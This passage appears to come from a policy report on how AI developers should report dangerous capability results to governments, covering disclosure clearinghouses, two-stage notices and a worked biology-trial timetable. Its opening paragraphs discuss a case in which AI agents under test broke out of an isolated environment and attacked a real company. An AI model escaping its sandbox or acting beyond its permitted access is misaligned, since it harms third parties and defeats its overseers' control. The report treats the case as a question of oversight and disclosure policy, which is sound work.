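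OpenAI could dispute each part. The agents broke the rules but may not have hidden it. The test was meant to bring out hacking skills, though not an attack on a real company. The last condition is the hardest to meet, since the damage was limited and nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the answer is "arguably" no. In Europe, OpenAI could also cite the exemption for research before release, at least for the unreleased model.

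OpenAI published a summary anyway, but by then the victim had noticed the break-in. If the agents had reached the internet and stopped there, outsiders might not have known. The test had also shown that the models could break out of an isolated environment and attack a real company on their own. A first-stage signal is meant for this kind of result, but no state law made the result reportable by itself.

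Even if a report had been mandatory, California's form would have required only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use. The form provides a first-stage disclosure but gives officials no right to a second. They would still not have learned how secure the test environment was, how OpenAI detected the escape, or how long that took. New York's office can write rules requiring more information after an incident, which may close part of this gap.

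Arnold and Llerena want companies to report surprising evidence of dangerous biological or cyber capabilities before anyone is hurt. If a full report would interfere with dealing with the problem, the company could send a simple notice first and the rest later. They also warn that if a risk assessment triggers the duty to report, companies have an incentive not to do one, so the law would have to require a minimum amount of testing.

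The Frontier Model Forum prefers narrow reporting duties. It fears that many minor reports would obscure the serious ones, and that companies would share less with each other if sharing exposed them to regulators. The second concern is stronger, but a regulator could avoid the problem by requiring developers to report only their own results, not what they learn from rivals. The number of reports looks manageable because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

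### A clearinghouse for warnings

More reports are worth having only if somebody can do something with them, which is the sixth premise. In 2024 a group of researchers who had interviewed 66 experts proposed a system called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities. (A dual-use capability can serve both harmful and useful ends.) They modelled it loosely on the way people report software flaws. It has three roles:

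- Finders discover the capability. They may be developers, hired evaluators, independent researchers or government testers.
- A coordinator receives their reports on a standard form. This would ideally be an office in the US government.
- Defenders respond. They include government agencies, AI companies, and others with a part to play, such as makers of synthetic DNA.

The coordinator sorts the reports by subject and urgency. It sends each important one to a standing group of defenders, such as health officials for a biology report or the Department of Energy for a nuclear one. If no agency covers a danger, such as a model that can copy itself, the coordinator handles the report until it finds an agency that will take it. It sends reports of threats that could kill hundreds of people or more to the president and the National Security Council.

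The researchers estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which is cheap if even one report prevents a serious attack. Congress has not created the office.

In the proposal's cyber scenario, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which informs CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council. The company tightens its security and adds safeguards. Government agencies then work with the company and use the model to find flaws across several industries so that they can be fixed. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, but the attack has little effect.

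The scenario is plausible, but the first message provides only a small part of what CISA and the defenders need. CISA has to test the model before it can judge the danger, and the defenders need the model to find the flaws. The year of preparation is also optimistic, because Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are only six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and Project Glasswing showed that patches can lag far behind the discovery of flaws.

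The proposal also depends on government bodies being able to use the reports. Kolt and colleagues say such a body needs good information security, technical skill, the authority and resources to act, and independence. They call this combination a new "muscle" for governments. A health ministry may have the authority to buy vaccines but nobody who can interpret an AI evaluation, while an AI security institute may have the expertise but not the authority.

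### What a bare signal allows

An official who knows only that a company's model has crossed its biology threshold can take some useful steps immediately, but others have to wait.

| Action | What the official needs to know |
|---|---|
| Call together experts with clearances | The signal |
| Ask the company to delay the release | The signal |
| Ask the company to guard the model better against theft | The signal |
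| Prepare a team to repeat the test | The signal |
| Ask other developers to run a similar test | The signal and the broad design of the test |
| Check vaccine and drug stocks | The name of the pathogen, or at least its type |
| Improve the screening of DNA orders | Which steps the model helps with, and some of the sequences |
| Develop a treatment | The pathogen and any changes to it |
| Order the company to delay the release | Evidence strong enough to defend the order, and a law that permits it |

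The first few actions gain time, and most of them involve the company or the official's own staff. Almost every action that would protect the public from a similar model built elsewhere requires details. The same is true of a cyber warning.

Asking for a delay is also much easier than ordering one. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market. The US has no general law granting this power, although its government reportedly suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5. If a company refuses a request to delay, most recipients of a bare signal can do nothing more.

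The signal may also be wrong. In the earlier example with 1 dangerous model in 20, a "crossed" result was right only 32 percent of the time. A step is worth taking if it costs less than what it would save in a real emergency, multiplied by the chance that the warning is right. A $20,000 expert meeting is worthwhile if it would save more than $62,500 in a real emergency, which is a very low bar. A $50 million vaccine order would have to save more than $156 million. If an independent second test raises the chance that the warning is right to 81 percent, the order would have to save only about $62 million.

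An official can justify minor, reversible steps on the first-stage signal alone, but should wait for confirmation and details before taking major ones. Waiting is harmless only if the details arrive soon, so the second-stage report should be due within a fixed time after the signal.

### One result from start to finish

The invented biology trial, in which volunteers with the model produced 15 workable plans and those without it produced 4, can show how a full protocol might work. The volunteers finish in mid-February, the graders finish on 1 March, and the company plans to release the model on 15 June. On 2 March it sends the AI security institute this form:

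| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | Notice 14, 2 March |
| Model | Unreleased, due out on 15 June |
| Threshold | Biology, version 3 |
| Answer | Crossed (one trial, unconfirmed) |
| Type of user | People with a basic science education |
| Safeguards | Off during the trial |
| Current access | Company staff only |
| Contact | A named biosecurity lead, available day and night |
| Expiry | 1 June, unless the company renews or withdraws the notice |

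The form leaves out the pathogen, the scores and the methods. The expiry date stops warnings from piling up after a company has fixed the problem or found a mistake in its test. Everything after that follows a timetable agreed before the trial.

| Date | Step | Borrowed from | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The company gives the institute a hash of its decision rule and chooses an outside body to hold the evidence | Hash commitments and the 2025 DNA-screening scheme | The company tries the test informally first and registers only trials that it expects to be reassuring |
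| 2 March | The company sends the form to the institute | Hit/no-hit exchange | The company puts off grading the plans |
| 4 March | The institute sends the health ministry a short warning with advice, and asks every developer to run a similar trial | Tearlines | The warning is too vague, or rivals guess why the institute is asking |
| 15 March | A second team confirms the result or rejects it | Checks on DNA matches | The second team repeats the first team's mistake |
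| 17 March | Recipients who have asked for details, and accepted the conditions, receive them | The 48-hour rule in Prüm II, and need to know | Nobody asks |
| 1 April | Makers of DNA-screening tools receive the parts they need | Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | One of them leaks |
| 1 June | The company includes the result and the state of its safeguards in its regular public report | Project Zero's deadlines | The report attracts attackers |
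| 1 March, a year later | The restrictions on the details end, except for any that outside experts renew | Reviews of classified documents | The experts renew everything without reading it |

The conditions for the second stage should be short enough for a busy ministry to meet in a day. A recipient would name the people who will read the material and the decision that depends on it, and agree not to share the material or use it to build a model. Within 30 days, it would have to report what it did, so that the institute could see where warnings lead to action.

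Each recipient would get only the information it needs to make its decision. The health ministry would learn the name of the pathogen, and the makers of screening tools would learn which steps of the plans involve ordering DNA. The institute's specialists would read the plans at the company's office without taking copies. Other developers would get only the broad design of the trial. The institute could run the trial on their models itself, so that it would not have to give them the grading scheme.

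This is stricter than the reporting scheme of Kolt and colleagues, which mainly protects commercial secrets. They would share details of how a company trains its models only with governments, but would also share evidence of dangerous biological capabilities with participating developers and independent experts. Their rule that developers must contribute information to receive it is worth keeping because it gives rivals a reason to report their own results.

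Several of the failures in the table have simple remedies. The deadline for the form could run from the day the volunteers finish, with two weeks allowed for grading, so the company would gain nothing by grading slowly. The institute could ask every developer for a biology trial each spring, whether or not anyone had reported a result, so rivals would learn nothing from the request. If no ministry had asked for details by 20 March, someone at the institute could phone the ministries and record why. The Dutch police had no such step for DNA matches that nobody followed up.

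The institute also needs a plan for withdrawing a false alarm. If the second team finds on 15 March that the graders misjudged the plans, the institute should tell everyone who received the 4 March warning before the day ends, so that the mistake does not last as long as the one about the botulinum toxin. If the second team cannot decide, the answer on the form changes to "cannot rule out", and the recipients keep their inexpensive precautions in place while testing continues.

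The hardest failure to prevent is a company never sending the form. No current law would clearly require the company to send it, and the institute could not force it to. But the institute has known since 10 January that a trial was under way. If the form hasn't arrived by early March, the institute can ask why, and then tell the public in June that the company registered a biology trial and did not report the outcome.

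Governments could rehearse all this before a real result arrives. For example, an institute could send a health ministry, on a Friday afternoon, a form marked as an exercise and time how long a qualified person takes to call back. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security measures, and incident response plans third in cost-effectiveness.
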